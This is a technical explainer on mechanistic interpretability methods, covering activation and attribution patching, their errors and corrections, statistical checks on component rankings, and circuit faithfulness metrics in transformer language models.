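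Real models are only partly additive, and Khemais tested how much this matters. Across 39 ablations in five small transformers, the additive theory predicted the models' answers less well as the interaction between components grew (rank correlation −0.83). At first there appeared to be a cut-off between the ablations that the theory described well and the rest, but it disappeared when he tested more ablations.

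The replacement value determines whether an experiment measures a level or a contrast, regardless of whether the experiment is called ablation or patching. Inserting zero measures a level, inserting the output from a corrupted prompt measures a contrast, and inserting an average over prompts measures how far the component's contribution is from its usual one.

Guo and colleagues tested for the distinction by replacing each component's output with zero and, separately, with its output from another prompt. They interpret a component as carrying content if the output from another prompt does more damage than zero. For the first MLP layer on factual prompts, the mean squared effect of using the other prompt's output was 2.31 times that of using zero.

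Simple arithmetic helps to judge that ratio. Suppose a component's contribution has an average of m and a variance of v across prompts, and that the two prompts in a pair are unrelated. In an additive model, the mean squared effects are:

inserting zero: m² + v

swapping: 2v

The swap has the larger effect whenever v is greater than m², that is, when the contribution varies between prompts more than it differs from zero on average. If m is 0, the ratio is exactly 2, so a ratio of 2.31 is only a little above what an additive component with no constant part would produce. This is compatible with the layer carrying content, but it doesn't require wrong content to be harmful in any special way.

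### Which question each ranking answers

Direct attribution is the natural way to find the heads that push a model towards a particular wrong answer. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) studies such a case. Jiao, Wang and Hu gave models several worked examples of an unknown arithmetic operation, one of which used the wrong operation. When the bad example turned Qwen3-4B's right answer into a wrong one, the model used the bad example's operation 81% of the time.

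Jiao and colleagues used contributions to the logits to find the heads responsible for the final choice. They introduced the bad example and selected the heads whose support for the right operation over the wrong one fell most. These heads were in late layers, where the model's confidence in an answer also first appeared. Direct attribution is useful here because it shows which answer each head supports in the run that went wrong. The researcher also doesn't remove anything, so self-repair can't hide a head's contribution.

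The objection is that these heads may only be passing on an earlier mistake, and the study's own results support it. Jiao and colleagues found a second set of heads, in early and middle layers, that paid disproportionate attention to certain examples and changed a great deal when those examples were wrong. They identified these heads by their attention and how much they changed, not by their contributions to the logits. Masking them reduced the late heads' support for the wrong operation. A ranking by direct effect would have included the late heads but missed some of the earlier heads that caused the error.

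No single number captures the importance of a head that has a large direct effect and a complete backup. On every prompt, the model uses the head but could do without it. Direct effect measures how much the head's own output contributes to the logits, while patching measures how much the logits change when the head's output is replaced and later components, including the backup, respond.

| Score | Question it answers |
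|---|---|
| Direct effect in the clean run | Which components write the answer into the final sum? |
| Difference in direct effect between two runs | Which components write what distinguishes the two prompts? |
| Denoising | Whose clean output brings the answer back when everything else starts out corrupted? |
| Noising | What does the model lose when one component has the wrong information and the others can respond? |
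| Zero ablation | What does the model lose without the component's output, including the part that never changes? |
| Growth in ablation effect after removing other components | Which components take over when those fail? |

Noising or ablation gives the relevant score for choosing a head to switch off, because the rest of the model will respond in use as it does in the test. But a low ablation score is a poor reason to dismiss a head with a large direct effect if the goal is to explain how the intact model produces its answer. One would first need to know whether later components replace the head's output when it is ablated or were already cancelling it in the intact model.

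## How can a ranking of components be checked?

Even if the researcher chose the prompts, the output measure and the patching direction carefully, a ranking of components can mislead in three ways, each of which needs its own test. The scores may be fast estimates that differ from the true patching effects. They may come from prompts that are too few or too similar. And components that score highly one at a time may behave differently when patched or ablated together.

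### Estimating every patching effect from one gradient

Activation patching takes a separate run for every component on every prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on one prompt of 1,024 tokens. For large models, researchers often use attribution patching instead, which estimates the effect of each patch without carrying it out:

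estimated effect = (a′ − a) · g

Here a is the component's output in the run to be patched, and a′ is its output in the other run. The gradient g is the rate at which the output measure changes with each coordinate of a. Two ordinary runs give a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass gives g for all of them.

The formula extends the slope at a in a straight line to a′, so it is exact only if the slope is constant between them. Attention weights don't meet this condition. When only one key changes, the weight on its position is a sigmoid of the match between query and key, which is steep in the middle and flat near 0 and 1. If the match falls from 5 to −1, the weight falls from 0.993 to 0.269, a drop of 0.72. But the slope at 5 is only 0.0066, so the formula estimates a drop of 0.04, and a key that determines where the head attends looks unimportant.

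Kramár and colleagues found many such false negatives among the queries and keys of Pythia-12B. To correct them, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the layers after them. They also describe false negatives that arise when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. For example, if the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1, but an estimate that overstates the indirect effect by 10% gives 0.01. To find components with cancelling effects, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer. They then average the absolute values of the estimates, which gives the size of an effect but not its sign.

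Researchers use the estimates mainly to decide which components to patch first. Exact patching then removes the false positives from the top of the list.

### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of attribution patching's error to how the whole later network responds to a patch. The curvature of that response was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the nonlinearity right next to the patched component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based only on that nonlinearity can therefore miss most of the error.

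Their own correction adds a second-order term. With δ = a′ − a, and H for the second derivatives of the output measure with respect to the component's output:

corrected effect = δ · g + ½ δ · Hδ

The curvature can also change along the way, so a multi-step version divides the patch into equal steps and recomputes the slope and curvature at the start of each one. For the attention weight in the example above, the results are:

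| Method | Change in attention weight |
|---|---|
| Slope only | −0.04 |
| Slope and curvature | −0.16 |
| Slope and curvature, five steps | −0.74 |
| Exact value | −0.72 |

Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the error was 18.1% with the slope alone, 12.0% with the one-step correction and 3.0% with five steps. In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction overshot and increased the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps reduced it to 18.0%. The gains were smaller on factual prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, five steps lowered the error only from 51.7% to 40.7%.

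Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small shows how such an error can affect a ranking. Over 50 IOI prompts, its true patching effect was the seventh largest of all 144 heads, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, which would leave it just outside a circuit of 26 heads. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, although the estimate was still only about half the true value. (Zhang and Wang call 4.11 a duplicate token head, but in the original circuit it is a previous token head.)

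The top 26 heads by estimated effect included 25 of the top 26 by true effect without the correction, and all 26 with it. Across all heads, the correction barely changed how well the estimated ranking matched the true one. Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the order of every pair of heads, was 0.568 before the correction and 0.567 after it.

The second-order term can also help identify estimates that may be inaccurate. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the uncorrected estimate, which gives a ratio of 1.32 for head 4.11. In Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

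The multi-step version is of limited use because it needs so much compute. According to Zhang and Wang, five steps take ten backward passes for each head on each prompt, while patching the head exactly takes one forward pass. For a short list of doubtful heads, exact patching takes less compute and is more accurate.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) describes a later method that uses the errors found by exact patching to correct the estimates for unpatched components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang noticed that on a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign. They patch a small sample of components, add the median error to every unmeasured estimate, and use the remaining exact patches on the components with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using all the patches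 on the components with the largest estimates. Adding the same number to all the unmeasured estimates doesn't change their order by signed value, so the smaller error doesn't mean that those components are ranked any better.

The error for a given component tends to be similar across prompts, so Zhang and colleagues learn a separate correction for each component from earlier prompts. These corrections can change the ranking. On factual prompts, they reduced the error of the average effects by 75% to 79%.

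### When the top of the list is right and the rest is not

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, examined whether the heads that resemble human brain activity are also the ones a model needs to complete abstract patterns such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. For Llama-3.1-70B, they compared attribution patching with exact patching of each head on the same prompts.

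| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation between effects | 0.983 |
| Spearman correlation between ranks | 0.60 |
| Overlap of the top 20 heads | 95% |
| Overlap of the top 50 heads | 90% |
| Overlap of the top 150 heads | 91% |

The two correlations differ because a few heads with large effects dominate the Pearson correlation, while the Spearman correlation uses only ranks and so counts all 5,120 heads equally. Most heads probably have effects close to 0, so a tiny error can move one of them past hundreds of others in the ranking without noticeably changing the Pearson correlation.

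These estimates are good enough for choosing heads to ablate, since 19 of the top 20 were correct, but they can't show that the head ranked 900th matters more than the one ranked 1,400th. A reader given only the Pearson correlation would have missed this problem, while one given only the Spearman correlation would have greatly underestimated the reliability of the top of the list.

Good agreement between attribution patching and exact patching in one model doesn't guarantee it in another. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that control robots. Attribution patching closely tracked exact patching in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5.

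Patching only the highest-ranked components can expose false positives, but finding a component that the estimate missed, such as head 4.11, requires exact patches further down the list. Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the remaining components and use the results to put a statistical bound on the effects they may have missed.

### Averages and spread across prompts

Exact patching measures a component's effect on one prompt, but a claim about a task concerns many prompts. The average effect across prompts is easier to interpret alongside the standard deviation, s, which measures how much the effect varies between prompts, and the standard error, s/√n for n prompts, which measures the uncertainty in the average. An approximate 95% confidence interval is the average ± 1.96 standard errors.

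Adding prompts narrows the confidence interval for a head's average effect but doesn't reduce how much the effect varies between prompts. Suppose a head's effects are normally distributed with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The 95% confidence interval is ±0.20 with 100 prompts and ±0.02 with 10,000, but the effect is negative on about 31% of prompts in both cases.

The best way to check whether one head really ranks above another is to subtract their effects on each prompt and compute a confidence interval for the mean difference. Suppose heads A and B have average effects of 0.5 and 0.4 over 100 prompts, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their separate intervals, 0.30 to 0.70 and 0.20 to 0.60, overlap widely. But if the two effects rise and fall together across prompts, the difference might have a standard deviation of only 0.3. The interval for the mean difference is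 then 0.04 to 0.16, which is good evidence that A ranks higher.

When a researcher measures 144 heads, the highest average is likely to be partly due to luck. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of heads, which makes each confidence interval about 1.8 times as wide. Alternatively, the researcher can select heads using one set of prompts and measure them on another.

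### Stopping when the result looks good

Researchers often watch results as they come in and stop once the evidence looks strong enough. This invalidates an ordinary confidence interval, which requires a sample size fixed in advance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) instead uses confidence sequences, which provide an interval at every sample size. With 95% probability, all of these intervals contain the true average, so the researcher can stop at any point.

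The narrower of Asiaee's two kinds of sequence is based on betting. Each possible value of the true average has an imaginary gambler, who starts with one dollar and bets on whether the next score will be above or below that value. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The sequence excludes any value whose gambler reaches 20 dollars. It excludes wrong values quickly when the scores vary little. The other kind uses only the number of scores and their possible range, not how much they vary.

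Asiaee applied both methods to circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the IOI task, restoring each circuit's heads together in the corrupted run. Average recovery was between 0.959 and 0.972. After 2,000 prompts, the interval was about ±0.070 without betting and ±0.005 with it. Establishing that the 13-head circuit recovers at least 0.90 on average took 1,875 prompts without betting and 102 with it.

The method needs scores with known limits, so Asiaee clips each recovery score to between 0 and 1, which hides any overshoot.

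A confidence interval also applies only to the kind of experiment that produced it. In a separate test, Asiaee simplified a network that classifies handwritten digits and swapped some of its internal values between images. When each value had at most a 20% chance of being swapped, the simplified network's fidelity to the original was between 0.94 and 0.99. At a 50% chance, fidelity was 0.67 or 0.58, depending on the measure.

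### How circuits change under resampling

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested whether searches find the same circuit on slightly different data. They created 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original one with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They then reran the whole search on each dataset. To compare the resulting circuits, they used the Jaccard index:

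Jaccard index = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one

Two circuits of 20 connections that share 15 score 15/25 = 0.6.

They found substantial instability at every stage. Even with exact patching, the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small varied a lot between IOI prompts. Gradient estimates added more error. The search then keeps or discards each connection, so a small difference in score between samples can move a connection across the cut-off and change the circuit, even if its average effect has hardly changed. For a ranking of heads, one can report how often each head reaches the top 10 or 20 across the resampled datasets, which separates heads that consistently rank in the group from those near the cut-off.

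Méloux and colleagues found many different circuits for the greater-than task when they varied several settings at once, including the kind of ablation and the way they averaged scores. This is weaker evidence of noise, because some of these settings change what the experiment measures. Different kinds of ablation could produce different circuits even with unlimited prompts. Resampling can't show whether a circuit holds for new kinds of prompts, so Méloux and colleagues also tested paraphrases and newly generated datasets.

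An experiment that varied only the replacement value shows more clearly how much that value matters. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the IOI task in several ways. The table shows how well each method's ranking of these components agreed with the ranking from inserting outputs from prompts with different names.

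| Replacement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 |
| Average output on the task | 0.825 |
| Output from another prompt of the task | 0.828 |
| Best constant | 0.907 |

Li and Janson use training to find the best constant, the fixed output that does the least damage to the model's predictions. They argue that an ablation can do harm both by removing information the model needs and by feeding later layers misleading or unusual input. The best constant keeps the second kind of harm as small as a fixed replacement can. For the median component, it did only 11% as much damage as zero did, so a ranking based on zero ablation may largely reflect how much replacing each component's output with zero disrupts later layers.

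Overlap between circuits can also depend on how a researcher breaks ties. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared two versions of a transformer that predicts steps in formal proofs, one of which had most of its weights set to zero. The top ten heads overlapped strongly when a fixed rule chose between heads with equal scores, but much less when the choice was random. A fixed rule can create overlap by itself. For example, a rule that always takes the lowest-numbered head will tend to pick the same heads in both models.

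### Why single scores don't add up

Suppose a researcher has measured the ablation effects of heads A and B separately and now ablates both. The joint effect is:

joint effect = effect of A + effect of B + pair interaction

The pair interaction is the amount by which either head's effect changes once the other has been ablated. The table gives three invented cases.

| Relationship | A alone | B alone | Both | Pair interaction |
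|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent contributions | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Either head can do the job | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| A works only through B | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Scoring components individually makes the pair look useless in the second case and twice as important as it is in the third. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found both kinds of interaction in the IOI circuit. Backup head 10.2 had a positive interaction of 0.26 with the name movers as a group. Each S-inhibition head had a negative interaction, as low as −0.503, with every duplicate token, previous token and induction head. These earlier heads supply information to the S-inhibition heads, so the effects of ablating them and ablating the S-inhibition heads partly overlap.

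Testing every pair can still miss interactions among three or more components. If any one of three heads can produce a behaviour alone, ablating one or two of them has no effect, but ablating all three removes the behaviour. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that a group's joint effect is the sum of the single effects plus one interaction for every subset of two or more components. For 26 heads, that is more than 67 million interactions, too many to measure separately. However, ablating the whole group takes only one run per prompt, and subtracting the single effects from the joint effect gives the sum of all the interactions.

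The same arithmetic works for groups, and it explains why ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small does less damage (3.68 logits) than ablating only the 26 in the IOI circuit (4.75). Ablating the other 118 heads alone does 1.44 logits of damage, so the total would be 6.19 if the two groups' effects added up. The interaction between the groups is −2.52. Ablating every head did less damage than ablating the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so the result isn't due to a few extreme prompts.

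### Two definitions of faithfulness

Faithfulness measures how well a circuit preserves the model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. One definition is a difference:

faithfulness gap = full model − circuit alone

A gap of 0 means the circuit matches the model on the chosen measure. For the 26-head circuit, the gap is the effect of ablating the other 118 heads, 1.44 logits. The other definition is a ratio:

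faithfulness ratio = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

A ratio of 1 means the circuit matches the model, and 0 means it does no better than the fully ablated model. If "everything" means all the attention heads, the ratio here is (3.68 − 1.44) / 3.68 = 0.61. The ratio makes tasks with different logit scales comparable, but like a recovery score, it becomes unstable when the denominator is small.

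One can also divide the damage from removing the circuit by the damage from removing all the heads, which gives 4.75 / 3.68 = 1.29. The same 26 heads therefore account for 61% of the behaviour when they are the only heads left intact and 129% when they are the only heads removed. Without interactions, the two percentages would be equal.

Faithfulness also depends on the ablation method. Wang and colleagues reported a gap of 0.46 for the same set of heads, less than a third of the 1.44 above. They replaced the other heads' outputs with averages, while Vaidvanathan and colleagues used outputs from individual prompts, and the experiments may differ in other ways too. Sheng and Fu cite 2024 work by Miller and colleagues as evidence that such choices change faithfulness scores in practice.

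### Faithfulness at every circuit size

A faithfulness score for one circuit depends on where the researcher cut off the ranking. A curve avoids this choice. The researcher adds components in ranked order and measures the faithfulness ratio at several sizes. The MIB benchmark by Mueller and colleagues summarises the curve in two numbers:

- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
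- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

Circuit size is the share of the model's connections that the circuit keeps. Keeping a head counts as keeping all its outgoing connections, so methods that rank heads and methods that rank connections can be compared on the same scale.

The six invented heads that showed how a partial circuit can recover more than 100% also show how the two measures differ. Averaging over the six circuit sizes in that example approximates each area:

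| Measure | Signed ranking | Absolute ranking |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 1.17 | 0.70 |
| CMD | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The signed ranking has a much better CPR because it leaves the harmful head until last. But it also has a slightly better CMD, even though it ranks the second-strongest influence below a head that contributes 0.1. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to CMD because a method that correctly identifies a strong negative component adds it early, which lowers the curve and worsens the score.

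*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* recommends CPR for finding components that make the model perform well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on a task, including unwanted behaviour. The example shows that even for the second purpose, CMD can't replace directly checking that the circuit includes the strongest negative components.

Zhang and Wang report MIB scores for plain attribution patching of connections, for a variant that averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, and for their own corrections. These are the results on the IOI task for two models.

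| Method | GPT-2 small, CPR | GPT-2 small, CMD | Gemma-2-2B, CPR | Gemma-2-2B, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.19 | 0.035 | 1.28 | 0.045 |
| Averaged gradients | 1.83 | 0.032 | 3.29 | 0.054 |
| One-step correction | 2.11 | 0.025 | 1.35 | 0.051 |
| Five-step correction | 2.24 | 0.025 | 2.15 | 0.054 |

The five-step correction beat both older methods on both measures in five of the six tested combinations of model and task. The exception was Gemma-2-2B on the IOI task, where averaging the gradients gave the best CPR but plain attribution patching gave the best CMD. A CPR of 3.29 means that the circuits' faithfulness ratio, averaged across sizes, was more than three times what it would be if they matched the model. These circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does, so they describe it poorly.

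*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests RelP, another gradient method designed with circuits in mind, on the MIB benchmark with Llama 3.1. It reports RelP's CMD averaged over three random seeds but takes the older methods' scores from the original MIB paper, so small gaps between RelP and those methods may partly reflect differences between the experiments.

A method can find faithful circuits without accurately estimating the effects of individual components. Zhang and Wang compared GIM, a method intended to find faithful circuits, with exact patching of individual heads. GIM's estimates were significantly less accurate than those of plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. They don't take this as a reason to reject GIM for its intended use, but it does mean that a good benchmark score can't replace comparing the estimates with exact patches.

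### Patching and removing the top heads together

Nguyen and colleagues tested top-ranked heads as a group on logic problems that a model solves step by step. At each step, the model chooses a premise, decides whether to stop choosing premises, and chooses a rule. They ranked heads by their average recovery score at the token just before each decision. They then restored the top heads together on newly generated prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, they restored 30 of the 1,024 heads, or about 3%, and they used the same proportion in other models.

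This restored nearly all of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs for choosing a premise and choosing a rule, and roughly 60% to 85% of it for deciding whether to stop. Results were similar in three prompt formats. Heads that read the facts and rules earlier in the prompt mostly restored much less as a group. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that many heads read the same information, so no small group carries enough of it.

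They also set the most important heads for all three decisions to zero, which again made up about 3% of the model. The share of correct reasoning steps fell to nearly zero. Removing the same number of random heads did much less damage, even when those heads came from the same layers. Removing the selected heads also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but by less. The selected heads are therefore especially important for these logic problems but not used only for them.

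A successful group test supports the choice of heads but not their order, because the same 30 heads give the same result in any order. Removing heads cumulatively tests the order as well. Pinier and colleagues did this in Llama-3.1-70B, starting with the heads with the highest patching scores. Removing the top 125 heads, or 2.4% of the total, reduced accuracy on their pattern task from 71.5% to below the 25% expected by chance.

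The comparison with random heads is essential for larger groups. After Pinier and colleagues removed 800 random heads, median accuracy was below 50%, so a 20-point fall would not have been evidence that a group of that size was special. When they removed 800 heads chosen for attending to the odd symbol out, such as the B in AAABAAA, accuracy was still 63.5%. Across 17 models, removing the top 12.5% of heads by patching score lowered accuracy by 43 percentage points more than removing random heads did. These random groups were the same size as the ranked ones but were not matched by layer, so some of the difference may come from which layers the top heads are in.
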